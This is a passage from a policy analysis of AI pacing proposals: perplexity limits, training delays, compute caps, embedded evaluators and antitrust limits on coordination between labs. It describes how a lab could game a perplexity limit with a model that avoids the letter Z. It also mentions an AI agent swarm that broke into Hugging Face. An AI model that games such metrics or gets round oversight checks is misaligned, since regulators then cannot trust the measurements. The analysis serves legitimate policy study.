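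Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that limiting pre-training perplexity would be good but weaker than other proposals. They show how a lab could game the limit with a model that never uses the letter Z. Suppose one token in a thousand contains a Z, and the model gives those tokens a probability of one in a billion where a normal model would be almost certain. This adds $\ln(10^9)/1000$, or about 0.021, to the loss. The lab would appear to have lost almost a year of progress at the pre-2026 rate, although few customers would notice any change except in spelling.

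Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, reads OpenAI's principles as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That reading is fair for now, because Altman and Brockman set no number or date. A limit that moves could still restrain a lab if someone outside the lab decided when to move it.

### Whether cheaper models escape

Many of the models labs released in 2026 were cheaper versions of existing ones, and most of the proposed rules would hardly affect them. The table covers a new model that is as capable as one already on sale but costs much less to run.

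| Rule | What it restricts | Effect on the cheaper model |
|---|---|---|
| Delay in pretraining | Training the next base model | None if the lab builds on an existing base |
| Pause on general release | New frontier models | Unclear, since Anthropic decides what counts |
| Waiting period | Research use of significantly more capable models | None |
| Perplexity limit | Base models that predict text better than the limit allows | None if its base stays above the limit |
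| Cap on computing for AI research | Total computing power | The cap applies, but each unit of computing does more research |

Cheaper models let someone run more copies, which weakens the case for exempting them on the grounds that they add no new skill. At a fifth of the price, the same budget pays for five times as many agents, which matters if the danger is a swarm like the one that broke into Hugging Face. A cap on computing, which Lifland prefers to Amodei's approach of blocking unsafe models, is the only rule in the table that clearly covers this risk. The cap would have to tighten as models became more efficient.

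Rules based on training compute may already miss important models. Kaplan writes that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53.

### Checking compliance

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Johnson reports that Anthropic has admitted METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as embedded evaluators.

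A promise not to begin a large pretraining run is easier to check than the 14-day wait. Such a run occupies many chips for weeks, so an evaluator who can see the lab's chip schedule could confirm that it had not begun. During the wait, any engineer could ask the new model for help with an experiment, so evaluators would need to read the logs of internal requests.

Perplexity is less objective than it looks, because OpenAI measures it on private code that its rivals cannot use, and labs divide text into tokens differently. An outside body could solve both problems by keeping a secret sample of text and scoring each model per character. It would also need to inspect how each lab trained its model, since a lab close to the limit benefits from a bad score.

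All of this depends on labs continuing to provide access. Labs can easily narrow voluntary arrangements, as Apollo complained OpenAI had done with its pilot.

### What competition law allows

An agreement between competitors to delay their products closely resembles the kind that competition law exists to prevent. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a concern for safety is a weak defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous work. European law leaves more room for such agreements, because it exempts those that promote technical or economic progress and share the benefit with consumers,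 if they restrict competition no more than necessary.

Without an agreement, each lab can still set and publish its own limit, as Anthropic did with its training delay, and a rival may choose to follow. Labs can also lobby together for a law. American courts generally protect joint lobbying, but private talks about launch dates would be much riskier.

The release game shows why regulators would be suspicious. In the example above, a cartel would cut each lab's releases from four a year to three, the same number that a planner worried about harm might choose. Regulators therefore could not tell from the number of releases whether labs were slowing down for safety or for profit.

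A law could take decisions about release timing away from the companies that profit from them. Amodei suggests that Congress let the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence decide when a pause is warranted, and he would leave states free to set stricter rules in most areas.
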